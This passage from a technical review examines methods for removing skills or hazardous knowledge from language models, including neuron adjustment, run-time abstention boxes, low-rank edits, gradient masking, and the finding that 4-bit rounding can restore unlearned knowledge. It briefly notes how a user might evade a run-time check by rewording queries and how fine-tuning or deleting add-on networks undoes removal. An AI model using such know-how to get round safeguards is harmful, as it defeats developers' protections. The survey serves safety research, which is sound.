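The tests covered four models with 2 to 70 billion weights, using GSM8K for mathematics and MBPP for Python. Adjusting more neurons removed more of the target skill and had little effect on MMLU scores, though Python scores fell slightly when the target was mathematics.

Li and colleagues also tried the pruning method of Pochinkov and Schoots. It removed mathematics and kept coding, but when they targeted coding, the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of their neurons. Li and colleagues suggest that the two skills share neurons. This may not be the whole explanation, because 0.01% is only about 46 neurons in a model the size of Mistral-7B. The nonsense looks more like what happened when other researchers deleted a few extremely active neurons.

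Neuron Adjust treats each neuron separately, so it can change a neuron's value on an unrelated input if that value falls in the wrong range. This may be why it didn't always separate languages well. On MLQA, a test of reading comprehension in seven languages, it removed English, Spanish or Hindi from Llama-3-8B fairly cleanly. But removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also substantially lowered the score in at least one other language.

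### Recognising a skill and withholding the answer

Li and colleagues' second method, Key Space Detection, looks at all the neurons in a feed-forward block together. It takes the list of activations h_1 to h_n that enters W_down and checks whether the list falls in a region typical of the forget data:

1. Run the model on the forget data and calculate the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each activation.
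2. Choose a width α.
3. At each step of an answer, check whether every h_i lies between μ_i − ασ_i and μ_i + ασ_i.
4. If so, stop and return the message "Your query is not valid." Otherwise, continue as usual.

The region is a box with one dimension for each neuron. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with α = 15 contained nearly all the mathematics questions. It contained no coding questions for α between 15 and 20, and a few above 20. Fifteen standard deviations is a very wide range, but an input falls outside the box if even one of the layer's 14,336 neurons is out of range. The box probably separates the two kinds of question because some neurons hardly vary on word problems and become much more active on code.

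Li and colleagues blocked both skills in Llama-3-70B using one box for each. The GSM8K score fell from 47.5% to 8.1% and the MBPP score from 61.1% to 0.5%, while MMLU barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.8%. According to the project page for *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, for most languages the method removed over 60% of performance in the target language and less than 12% in the others. These figures somewhat overstate the method's typical performance, because Li and colleagues reported the best of three runs for each experiment.

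This method blocks the skill without removing it. The weights are unchanged, and the model computes everything it needs for the answer until the check stops it, so anyone who can run the model without the check has the full skill. The remaining 8.1% on GSM8K probably comes from questions that fell outside the box and got normal answers. A user might also evade the check deliberately by rewording a question until one neuron leaves its range. Li and colleagues tested ordinary questions but did not test attempts at evasion.

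The box may also capture something narrower than the skill. Li and colleagues reran MMLU after removing each language, and the score fell by less than 5% with both methods. MMLU is in English, so a model that had lost English could not have kept its score. The methods must have responded to something more specific, such as the kind of passage that MLQA uses.

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent run-time method that replaces the fixed box with small trained networks. The networks take the token's main vector after each of the last four layers as input and multiply selected entries by numbers between 0 and 1. Training pushes these multipliers towards 0 on forget data and 1 on retain data. On questions about invented authors, the multipliers averaged between 0.01 and 0.06 on the forget data and between 0.79 and 0.85 on the retain data,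 so the method still weakened the selected entries by 15–21% on data where it should have left them unchanged.

When Prenkaj and colleagues removed knowledge of real people, selecting the top 1% of entries instead of the top 10% left more of the knowledge in place and did more damage to other abilities, because the small networks suppressed the remaining entries harder. The researchers describe the knowledge as "gone" because the model resisted adversarial questions better than it did with other methods. But the original weights are unchanged, so deleting the small networks would restore the knowledge.

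### A small change to every matrix

In January 2026 Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, described a method that does change the weights. It uses LoRA, which normally teaches a model something, to make it worse at one task. For each weight matrix W in the attention and feed-forward blocks, it learns

```
new W = W + 8 × B A
```

where A has two rows and B has two columns. The change has rank 2, meaning that it picks up only two mixtures of the matrix's inputs and adds only two mixtures to its outputs. In a matrix the size of Mistral-7B's W_gate, it would have 36,864 adjustable numbers, compared with 58.7 million weights. It can alter every neuron slightly without deleting any, which suits a skill that lies along a direction shared by many neurons.

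Fu and colleagues train A and B on questions with one right and one wrong answer, together with samples of general text:

```
skill loss = log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)
text loss  = average squared length of 8 B A h on general text
```

Here h is the matrix's input. The text loss limits the change's effect on ordinary text. Two further penalties keep the entries of A and B small and push many of them to zero.

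They applied this to 24 tasks, one at a time, in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Accuracy on the target task fell by 20 points or more on 12 tasks, by 10 to 17 points on seven and by less than 5 points on four, and it rose on one. The table shows some of the best and worst cases. Before any change, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.12 and its general score, an average over new questions from all 24 tasks, was 49.7%.

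| Target | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Perplexity after | General score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 11.11 | 51.6 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4 | 19.4 | 11.21 | 48.0 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9 | 51.5 | 11.29 | 46.0 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 94.9 | 56.4 | 12.42 | 37.9 |
| Dialogue | 82.5 | 0.0 | 13.56 | 41.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 | 24.1 | 17.18 | 42.6 |
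| Language generation | 100.0 | 77.8 | 50.60 | 41.5 |
| Language understanding | 100.0 | 96.7 | 13.55 | 47.7 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5 | 75.0 | 11.04 | 51.9 |

The clearest failure was language generation. The model still answered 77.8% of the target questions correctly, but its loss on Wikipedia text rose by 1.5 nats. Fu and colleagues describe this as possible over-removal and say that generation depends on widely shared parts of the model. The removal could hardly have worked, since predicting Wikipedia text is itself a form of language generation. Average perplexity across tasks rose from 11.12 to 13.90, but would have risen only to 12.30 without this task.

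The score of zero on mathematics is suspicious, even though it looks like a perfect removal. In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues count an answer as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than the wrong one. A model that could no longer distinguish the two would score about 50%. If the table uses the same measure, a score of zero means that the model consistently gave the wrong answer a higher probability, so it must still have been able to distinguish them. Fu and colleagues say they want the two answers to be equally likely, but the skill loss keeps falling after that point, which rewards the model for making wrong answers more likely than right ones.

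Moral reasoning has a similar problem. All three sample questions for the general test, such as whether it is wrong to steal, have the answer "yes". If the training questions were mostly like this, the model could have lowered its score just by learning to say "no".

Each test also had only a few dozen questions, so the rise in spatial reasoning may come from a single extra correct answer. None of the 24 tasks tested programming, so we can't tell whether removing mathematics this way would have spared that skill.

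Fu and colleagues compared their trained low-rank change with eight methods that find a skill's most important components and add noise to them. One task was to predict "Bob" after "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to". The low-rank change lowered accuracy by 43 points and left perplexity at 11.2. The best of the other methods lowered accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104. This is good evidence that training a small change does less damage than adding noise to whole components, but they did not test deleting carefully chosen neurons or weights.

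They conclude that skills have a low-rank structure, because rank 2 worked more consistently than ranks 1, 4 and 8. On common-sense questions, rank 2 lowered accuracy by 21 points and the other ranks by only 3. But a rank-4 change can do anything a rank-2 change can, so its weaker result must come from the training, not from the skill having only two dimensions. In *LUNE*'s low-rank unlearning (2025), by contrast, raising the rank from 2 to 16 generally improved both forgetting and the preservation of other abilities. *BLADE* (2026) justifies low rank more modestly, as a way to limit how far the weights can drift.

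### Weights, neurons and disruption

Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, reported on hundreds of small experiments with unlearning methods, run over eight months. Almost all of the methods made the model worse on the forget data, but retraining usually restored the ability almost at once.

The methods that Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) rejected in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* include two kinds of deletion. One deleted neurons by their activity, much as Pochinkov and Schoots had. The other scored each weight by multiplying the activation before it by the activation after it, then deleted the highest-scoring weights. They call deleting weights "dramatically better" and conclude that neurons are too coarse a unit, which agrees with Christ and colleagues' results on mathematics. However, the two methods also used different scores, and the model,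 Pythia-14M, had only 14 million weights. Both methods did worse than ordinary gradient training.

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* attributes the side effects to the model forgetting more than the target fact. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by forgetting the fact, but also by forgetting what "capital" means or that a noun should follow "is". The paper estimates that unlearning this fact also unlearns that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. In the same way, unlearning dangerous biology would damage harmless biological concepts. This could explain why retraining on harmless biology brings the dangerous facts back, since it would repair the concepts they depend on.

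Many methods damage the model and then repair it by retraining on retain data. Sondej and colleagues try to avoid the damage with a rule they call Disruption Masking. For each weight, they compare the gradient that would worsen the model on the forget data with the gradient that would improve it on the retain data. They update the weight only if both gradients would move it in the same direction, which is true of about half of the weights at any step. Because the gradient from a single batch of text is noisy, they use a running average of the retain gradients.

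They combine this with two other techniques. They rescale the unlearning gradients to a constant size, because the gradients otherwise shrink and progress slows. They also train a second copy of the model on the forget data and calculate the unlearning gradients from that copy. They reason that unlearning soon makes the unwanted ability inactive, after which gradients can't be used to locate it, and that training the copy makes it active again. They change only W_gate, or the first matrix in blocks without gates.

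They used this to remove Python from Pythia-14M while raising the loss on Wikipedia text by no more than 0.05 nats. After 300 passes of relearning, the loss on Python was still 8.5 nats. Guessing evenly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens would give 10.8, so very little of the ability had returned. But 300 passes is a short test, and a commenter on their post asked whether they had done enough relearning. A model this small can hardly do mathematics, so the experiment can't test whether the method avoids the damage to mathematics that removing code usually causes. One of the researchers called the drop in accuracy on dangerous biology in Llama-3.2-1B "underwhelming".

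*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) complicates the case for finer units. Sondej and Yang used the damage to one fact about a capital to predict which changes would damage another fact. Blocking changes to single weights left unwanted damage at 33% of the intended effect, while blocking whole rows and columns reduced it to 5%. The harm followed rows and columns, but its exact position within them shifted from one fact to another, so masking single weights missed much of it.

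Rows and columns were still too coarse, because one activation can take part in several features. Sondej and Yang therefore find the directions most common across the forget texts and subtract them from the activations and gradients before calculating each update. The remainder should be specific to the facts they want to remove.

They also found that unlearning usually lasts only if it barely raises the loss on retain data. Across 50 runs, unlearning that raised this loss by less than 0.1% survived retraining on other facts from the same subject, but retraining could usually reverse whatever the model lost beyond that threshold. On dangerous biology and cyber questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction in accuracy that survived retraining was more than 30 times as large as with the best competing method. The ratio is this high only because the competing method's reduction was at most a few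 percentage points.

This result is about facts, and the method may not transfer to skills. Sondej and Yang warn that the method assumes common directions are irrelevant, which may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness. The assumption could also fail for coding, because nearly every program uses variables, brackets and loops. The directions for these would be among the most common in a sample of code, so the method would protect them.

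### Selectivity, permanence and access to the weights

| Method | What it changes | Needs software at run time | Tested against relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Adjust | values of selected neurons | yes | no |
| Key Space Detection | the final answer | yes | no |
| SCALPEL | two directions in each matrix | no | no |
| Disruption Masking | single weights, mostly in W_gate | no | yes, briefly |

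Key Space Detection has the best selectivity figures, but it has the advantage that it can't affect any input outside the box. Its low rate of side effects therefore shows only that the box rarely includes questions unrelated to the skill. The other methods lack this advantage because they change the computation itself. Nobody has compared all the methods on the same model and skill, and the tests range from text prediction to multiple-choice questions.

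Relying on software at run time may be acceptable for a company that keeps its weights private. Setting up either of Li and colleagues' methods on Llama-3-8B took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The company can also widen a box or add another without retraining.

For an open-weight model, a developer can merge a low-rank change into the weights, so people who download the model never receive the original. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) merges such changes before testing whether they survive rounding. But merging does not make a change hard to reverse. The exact opposite of a rank-2 change is also rank-2, so even fine-tuning that trains very few parameters could in principle undo SCALPEL completely. Fu and colleagues did not test how much data or training that would take.

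## Unlearned knowledge that returns when weights are rounded

Like retraining, rounding the weights to 4 bits can undo a removal, even when the only aim is to save memory. Most unlearning methods change each weight very slightly, and rounding erases many of these changes.

In the earlier example group, the 4-bit levels are 0.05 apart and a weight of 0.12 rounds to 0.10. If unlearning moves this weight to 0.121, it still rounds to 0.10 and the change is lost. If unlearning moves it to 0.13, it passes the midpoint between two levels and rounds to 0.15, so rounding turns a change of 0.01 into one of 0.05.

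A small change to a weight can survive rounding if the weight starts close to the midpoint between two rounded values. If those values are 0.05 apart and the starting points are evenly spread, a change of 0.001 has a 2% chance of crossing a midpoint. If 50 weights each change by 0.001, on average one of them jumps by 0.05 after rounding and the other 49 don't change. The average change is the same as before rounding, but it is concentrated in a few arbitrary weights. At 8 bits the step is about 0.003, so about a third of the weights would move, each by about 0.003. Only experiments can show whether the model still forgets after rounding.

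### What 4-bit rounding brought back

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, first showed that rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can restore much of the knowledge that unlearning has suppressed. In one experiment, they used unlearning to suppress a seven-billion-weight model's knowledge of the Harry Potter novels while trying to keep its knowledge of a related fan wiki.

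The experiments used two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to raise the loss on the forget data. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the forget data less likely, but its updates weaken as the model moves away from the original. Each method was combined with one of two safeguards, either further training on the retain data or a penalty for predictions on that data that differ from the original model's.

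To measure verbatim memory, they gave the model the start of a passage and compared its continuation with the real text. They scored the overlap with ROUGE, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| never trained on the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
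| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed little, but at 4 bits three of the four models could again recite much of the text. Across the novels and a second dataset of BBC news articles, Zhang and colleagues report that models with a safeguard kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. These percentages seem to compare each model with the original at the same precision. For example, their 89% for gradient ascent with the prediction penalty is 75.6 divided by the rounded original's 85.3. Dividing by the unrounded original's score would give 76%.

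Rounding also repaired damage that unlearning had done. With the same method, the score on questions about the wiki rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the 50.5 that the original model scored after rounding. This suggests that rounding had reversed much of the update, including its side effects. Rounding also partly undid refusal training. In a test about famous people, training a model to reply that it did not know the answer had lowered its score from 76.4 to 25.7, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 47.3.

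GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results as plain rounding on the news articles. Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of unlearned knowledge to the low learning rates used in unlearning, typically 10^−5 or less, compared with 3 × 10^−4 in the original training of Llama 3 8B. Their method, SURE, raises the learning rate to 10^−4 and updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget data. When SURE was used with gradient ascent and the prediction penalty, verbatim memory stayed between 16 and 17 before and after rounding. However, the wiki score at 4 bits was 35.5, compared with 51.3 without SURE.

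Not every experiment has found this recovery. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* repeated the same four combinations on the same two datasets, and none of the models recited more text at 4 bits than at full precision. Some had forgotten little to begin with, but gradient ascent with the prediction penalty had reduced recitation of the novels to zero, where it stayed at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports no recovery on the novels for its own method, though knowledge of the news articles rose by 9.4 points after 4-bit rounding. Forgetting with the method in *KUDA* (2026) also largely survived at 8 and 4 bits, including on hazardous knowledge, with some loss of other abilities at 4 bits. Recovery evidently depends on the unlearning method and how a developer trains with it.

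### How far each weight can move

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, argue that the problem is more basic than a poorly chosen learning rate. If a developer changes many weights and wants to protect the model's other abilities, each weight can move only a little:

```
change in each weight ≤ sqrt(2ε / (|C| × F))
```

Here ε is the largest acceptable rise in loss on the retain data, and |C| is the number of weights that may change. F, the diagonal Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the right answers, and it measures how sensitive the retain predictions are to these weights.

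The bound follows from a standard approximation in which moving one weight by a small amount δ raises the retain loss by about ½Fδ². Moving |C| weights by δ then raises it by about ½|C|Fδ². Setting this equal to ε and solving for δ gives the bound. The bound applies to the typical change per weight, since one weight can move further if others move less.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Sadhu and colleagues set ε to 0.02 and F to 1. If all 8.03 billion weights share the change equally, each can move by about 2.2 × 10^−6. They report that the smallest bin in their 4-bit format is about 8.4 × 10^−4 wide, roughly 380 times as large.

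The weak point is F, which they assumed to be about 1 and did not measure. An average squared gradient of 1 over 8 billion weights means a gradient norm of about 90,000, far larger than developers normally see when training such models. If F were 0.000007, the bound would equal the bin width. The formula therefore doesn't prove that changes spread over the whole model must be too small. They did measure small changes, typically 1.2 × 10^−6 for gradient ascent on all the weights, but the low learning rates that Zhang and colleagues point to are a simpler explanation.

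### Locate, project, enlarge

Sadhu and colleagues designed a method called MANSU to make unlearning survive rounding. They tested it on the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. It has three steps:

1. Locate. Run the model on each question with the right answer and with a wrong one, and estimate how much each connection between the model's parts contributes to the difference. Rank the feed-forward blocks by the total for their incoming connections, and call the top blocks the "circuit".
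2. Project. Train only those blocks, raising the loss on the hazardous questions. Skip the weights to which the retain predictions are most sensitive, and penalise any change in the model's predictions on general questions.
3. Enlarge. After training, find every weight in those blocks that moved by less than 8.4 × 10^−4, and increase its movement to that amount in the same direction.

The circuit is very coarse, because it is made up of whole feed-forward blocks. The main text lists ten, but the appendices show that the main results used only the top five. Those five contain 71,680 neurons and about 880 million weights, or 11% of the model. The 3.2% figure that Sadhu and colleagues give is the share of the model's weights that ended up different.

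The choice of blocks had some effect. The model's score on the hazardous questions fell to 43.0% with the chosen blocks, 50.0% with five random ones and 55.1% with the five lowest-ranked. However, the researchers drew only one random set. They also write that "localization alone is insufficient". According to their bound, changes would reach the bin width only if a developer altered about 56,000 weights or fewer, less than five neurons' worth.

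The third step therefore determines how far each weight moves in the direction set by training. The training uses a learning rate of 10^−6 for at most 30 steps, and its optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A weight can then move by about 3 × 10^−5 in total, so the enlargement multiplies nearly every change by at least 28. The final change is about a tenth of the average weight in those blocks, which is 0.009.

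### Results before and after rounding

The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly. Guessing would score 25.

| Method | Hazardous biology, 16 bits | Hazardous biology, 4 bits | Retained biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 76.3 | – | 76.3 | 60.3 |
| gradient ascent, all weights | 26.0 | 31.0 | 26.0 | 23.5 |
| gradient ascent, three layers | 54.7 | 57.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 |
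| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 50.3 | 56.3 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 52.3 | 57.3 |

With MANSU, the score fell by 33.3 points and then by another 4.0 after rounding. NPO came close to MANSU on every measure, and its score also fell after rounding. Sadhu and colleagues write that NPO achieved only half as much forgetting, but their table shows a drop of 32.0 points.

They conclude that 4-bit rounding amplifies MANSU's forgetting. But they did not test the original model at 4 bits, so the extra 4 points may only reflect rounding's general harm to the model. Zhang and colleagues' original model also recited less after rounding.

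The loss on MMLU is uncertain. Sadhu and colleagues report a loss of 3.0 points in their main results, which would mean a score of 57.3. But in a test of different sizes of enlargement, they list the same run with a loss of 11.5 points, which would mean a score of 48.8. The larger loss seems more likely, because 48.8 falls between the scores for a smaller enlargement (50.1) and a larger one (47.9), while 57.3 is well above both. If the larger loss is correct, NPO preserved general knowledge much better.

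The model also lost 24 points on the biology questions it was meant to retain. These questions seem to come from the same pool as the hazardous ones. If so, the experiment can't show whether the model would keep its knowledge of harmless biology, though a developer who wants to remove the whole subject might welcome the loss.

The method removed less from Qwen3-8B. The biology score fell from 80.3 to 61.7, and then to 58.1 after rounding, while the MMLU score fell by only 1.2 points.

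The results also conflict with the idea that rounding erases changes smaller than a bin. When Sadhu and colleagues left out the third step, the score was 51.3 before rounding and 50.5 after. If rounding had erased the small changes, the score should have returned to nearly 76.3. Gradient ascent on all the weights made changes hundreds of times smaller than a bin, yet the score rose by only 5 points after rounding. A likely reason is that some weights start close enough to a midpoint to cross it. Even one weight in a thousand would be 8 million weights.

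Some recoveries were larger. A variant of NPO had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the cybersecurity questions from 53.7 to 27.0, and rounding the weights raised it to 40.3, recovering half of the loss. Rounding therefore still risks restoring unlearned knowledge, even as measured by multiple-choice tests.

### Does an enlarged change always register?

Sadhu and colleagues describe unlearning as guaranteed by construction to survive rounding, because every changed weight moves by at least the smallest bin width. This would be enough if the levels were evenly spaced and the movement were a full step, but neither is true here.

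The 4-bit format, NF4, has 16 fixed levels between −1 and 1, which the program multiplies by a scale of typically 0.015. The levels are closer together near zero than towards the ends. The smallest gap, between 0 and 0.0796, is about 0.00119 after scaling. Sadhu and colleagues multiply this gap by an adjustable factor of 0.704 to get the enlarged change of 0.00084.

Rounding can erase a change of this size even where the levels are closest together. The levels around zero are −0.00137, 0 and 0.00119, so every weight between −0.00068 and 0.00060 rounds to zero. A weight of −0.00050 that moves up by 0.00084 becomes 0.00034, and its stored value is zero before and after. If the starting weights were evenly spread within each interval, about 66% of those in this interval would change their stored value. In the widest interval, near the negative end, only 24% would.

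Moving each weight by the full smallest gap would raise these figures to 93% and 34%. It would also remove slightly more of the hazardous knowledge, but with a larger loss on MMLU.

The appendices restrict the guarantee to weights near zero and give their share of the total as about 65%. That figure can't be right, because the appendices also give the average size of a weight as 0.60 of the scale. If 65% of the weights were below 0.08 of the scale and none exceeded the scale, the average could be at most 0.40.

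If the weights use the 16 levels about equally often, roughly half of the enlarged changes would alter a stored value. That would still be more than 100 million weights, which may well be enough to keep the model unable to answer after rounding, even though the other edits would be lost.

### Low-rank updates and selected layers

Two other remedies from 2026 are also meant to make each change larger. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* trains a low-rank change to each matrix and merges it into the weights before rounding. The paper argues that this concentrates the update. But a low-rank change can alter every weight in a matrix, so the larger changes probably come from the learning rate of at least 10^−4, which is at least ten times the usual rate.

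It worked best on the Harry Potter novels, with gradient ascent and the prediction penalty. The model scored zero on questions about the novels both before and after 4-bit rounding. On the wiki questions, which test retained knowledge, it scored 62.2 at full precision and 50.3 at 4 bits, compared with 69.6 and 51.1 for the original. Unlearning therefore lowered the 4-bit score by less than a point. The same combination failed on the news articles, where the model's verbatim score before rounding was 52.3, only slightly below the original's 56.9.

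The other remedy, FOM-UL, updates only a few whole layers. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, rank the layers by a ratio like the one Pochinkov and Schoots used for neurons, but with the size of a layer's gradient instead of a neuron's activity. Training raises the loss on the forget data, pushes the model's predictions on that data away from the original model's, and lowers the loss on the retain data. If too much of the unwanted knowledge remains, the method adds the next-ranked layer to those it updates.

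They also estimated the share of edits that survive 4-bit rounding, which the low-rank paper does not report. The table gives this share for Llama-3.2-1B and the model's scores on a set of factual questions. The original model scored 58.0 on the forget data and 29.0 on the retain data.

| Method | Edits counted as surviving | Forget score, full precision | Forget score, 4 bits | Retain score, full precision | Retain score, 4 bits |
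|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | 0.7% | 42.4 | 59.4 | 20.7 | 16.7 |
| NPO | 0.9% | 20.6 | 36.8 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| SURE with NPO | 2.8% | 16.0 | 24.2 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| FOM-UL | 5.6% | 12.4 | 24.4 | 29.0 | 20.4 |

FOM-UL had the highest share of surviving edits, but its forget score nearly doubled after rounding. SURE had half that share and ended with almost the same forget score. FOM-UL retained slightly more at 4 bits, although its advantage shrank from 9.4 points to 2.4.

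The 5.6% share is unreliable. Ranjan and colleagues count an edit as surviving if it is at least half a step. With a step of 0.05, a move from 0.08 to 0.11 passes this test, although both values round to 0.10. A move from 0.12 to 0.13 changes the stored value but fails the test. They also report that the median FOM-UL edit was 1.18 times half a step. If so, more than half of the edits should have passed, unless the two figures cover different sets of weights. The original model also has exactly the same four scores on four different datasets, which is another reason for caution.

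Rounding is less of a risk when a developer removes a capability by deleting weights. Zero is one of the 16 levels in the example group and in NF4, so plain rounding leaves a deleted weight at zero. GPTQ's compensation could change that weight, and the developer would then have to set it back to zero. Kum and colleagues deleted coding weights only after compression, so they did not test deleting them first.

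## Reserving neurons for a capability during training

Most removal methods start with a finished model, after training has determined where each ability lies. A developer who trains a model from scratch can instead reserve some neurons for an ability, let only those neurons learn from examples of it, and delete them afterwards without having to search for them. Topographic training affects where similar neurons lie, and group lasso affects how many neurons a network uses, but neither assigns specific neurons to a specific ability.

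### Deciding which weights learn from which text

During ordinary training, every text adjusts every weight in proportion to that weight's gradient. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. Each text then trains the parts of the model where its mask is 1 as usual and leaves the parts where it is 0 unchanged.

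*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out two drawbacks of masking the gradients of activations, which earlier work did in only some layers. Masking the gradient at a neuron's activation h_j stops a text from changing the neuron's incoming weights, but its outgoing weights, the column down_j, still learn from the text because their gradient is h_j multiplied by the gradient at the block's output. Masking also cuts off gradients that would have passed through the neuron to earlier layers, which disrupts those layers' training.

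Shilov and colleagues therefore mask the gradients of the weights themselves, a method they call Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer and treat three kinds of text differently:

| Text | What makes the prediction | What learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| labelled as forget data | the whole model | only the reserved part |
| labelled as retain data | the model with the reserved part at zero | everything else |
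| unlabelled | the whole model | the whole model |

During training on forget data, the reserved neurons can build on what the other neurons have learned, such as grammar. Training on retain data trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved neurons, so deleting them later does little harm. Only a sample of the harmless text has to be used as retain data, and Shilov and colleagues used 10% in one experiment and 25% in another. The remaining text is unlabelled and includes any forget examples that a classifier has missed. After training, the developer sets the reserved neurons' weights to zero.

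### Where missed examples end up

The main weakness of filtering is that the model still learns from unwanted examples the classifier misses. With Selective Gradient Masking, these missed examples train the whole model, but much of the unwanted ability still ends up in the reserved part, an effect that Cloud and colleagues called absorption.

Suppose the capability is Spanish. Once labelled examples have made the reserved neurons active on Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also activates them strongly. The gradient for down_j grows with h_j, so training on the text changes those neurons' columns most. The reserved neurons already predict much of the text correctly, so other neurons have less error to learn from.

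Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a finished model by measuring the gradients that Spanish and English texts produced without any masks. Relative to the size of the weights, the Spanish gradients were mainly in the reserved part. But in the other weights, the Spanish gradients were nearly as large as the English ones, so the gradients only partly explain the effect.

They also measured how much Spanish the rest of the model learned. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training included 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

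These figures may be too low. A model without its reserved neurons may give Spanish words almost no probability, even if it retains some information about how they fit together. In their other experiments, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by training one extra number for each token in the vocabulary, which can make Spanish words more likely overall without adding any knowledge of Spanish. They did not apply this correction when they measured leakage.

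### Removing Spanish

The Spanish experiment used a model with 64 million weights, trained on short children's stories in English and their Spanish translations. In each of the model's 12 layers, 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons were reserved for Spanish. Spanish made up about 60% of the training tokens, so the reserved part was small for what it had to learn.

When 1% of the Spanish had no label, the masked model's loss on Spanish after the deletion was almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish. A model trained on filtered data that still contained that 1% predicted Spanish noticeably better. The masked model was slightly worse at English than the filtered model, with about the same loss as the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. Compared with the original form of gradient routing, it was worse at Spanish, as intended, and better at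 English, whatever share of the Spanish was unlabelled.

Reserving neurons has an advantage over filtering only when the labels are imperfect. If a classifier finds every Spanish text, filtering removes the model's Spanish just as well and harms its English less.

### Removing biology

Biology is harder to target than a language, since Armstrong and colleagues found no separate neurons for different school subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's topic classifier to label biology articles, which contained 3.7% of the tokens. This time they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each of 16 layers for biology.

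For comparison, the researchers also trained models on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. All models had the same compute budget. To make the losses easier to interpret, the researchers estimated how much compute an ordinary model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the same loss. The table gives this as a percentage of the full training budget, so 100 means no change.

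| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak filter | 5 | 93 | 110 |
| strict filter | 4 | 33 | 115 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 1 | 62 | 95 |

Masking removed the most biology. The estimate of 1% is a slight extrapolation, because the smallest model used for the conversion had about 1.8% of the largest one's compute. The loss was higher across biology text generally, rather than on a few extremely unlikely tokens.

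Shilov and colleagues report that masking reduced general knowledge, relative to an unfiltered model, by as much as training with 5% less compute would, though other parts of their paper give 6%. The filtered models were trained on other subjects in the time that filtering saved, and ended up better at them than the unfiltered model. Compared with the weakly filtered model, the loss from masking was therefore equivalent to about 14% of compute.

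The side effect on related subjects was much larger. Masking left the model as good at medicine, chemistry and environmental topics as an ordinary model trained with 62% of the compute, compared with 93% for the weak filter. Absorption is a likely cause. If the reserved neurons respond to biology in an unlabelled medical article, they may also learn some of the medicine, which is lost when the developer deletes them. The strict filter did even worse because it removed those articles from training. For the same ability in the related subjects, masking left less biology than either filter, but a developer who mainly wants to protect medicine would be better off with the weak filter.

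Even before the deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Reserving 256 neurons per layer and letting W_down and the token vectors learn from all the text raised this to 70%. The deletion then lowered it to 12%. This version would suit a developer who wants to give the full model to trusted users and the reduced one to everybody else.

### Relearning biology

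Shilov and colleagues tested whether the removal lasted by fine-tuning all the weights on half biology text and half other text until the model matched the unfiltered model's loss on biology. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's internal vectors for the text to be forgotten towards a random direction, while keeping its vectors for other text close to their original values.

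| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| weak filter | 85 million |
| strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

The whole dataset contained only about 137 million biology tokens, and restoring the biology knowledge took two thirds as many. RMU had evidently left most of the knowledge in the weights.

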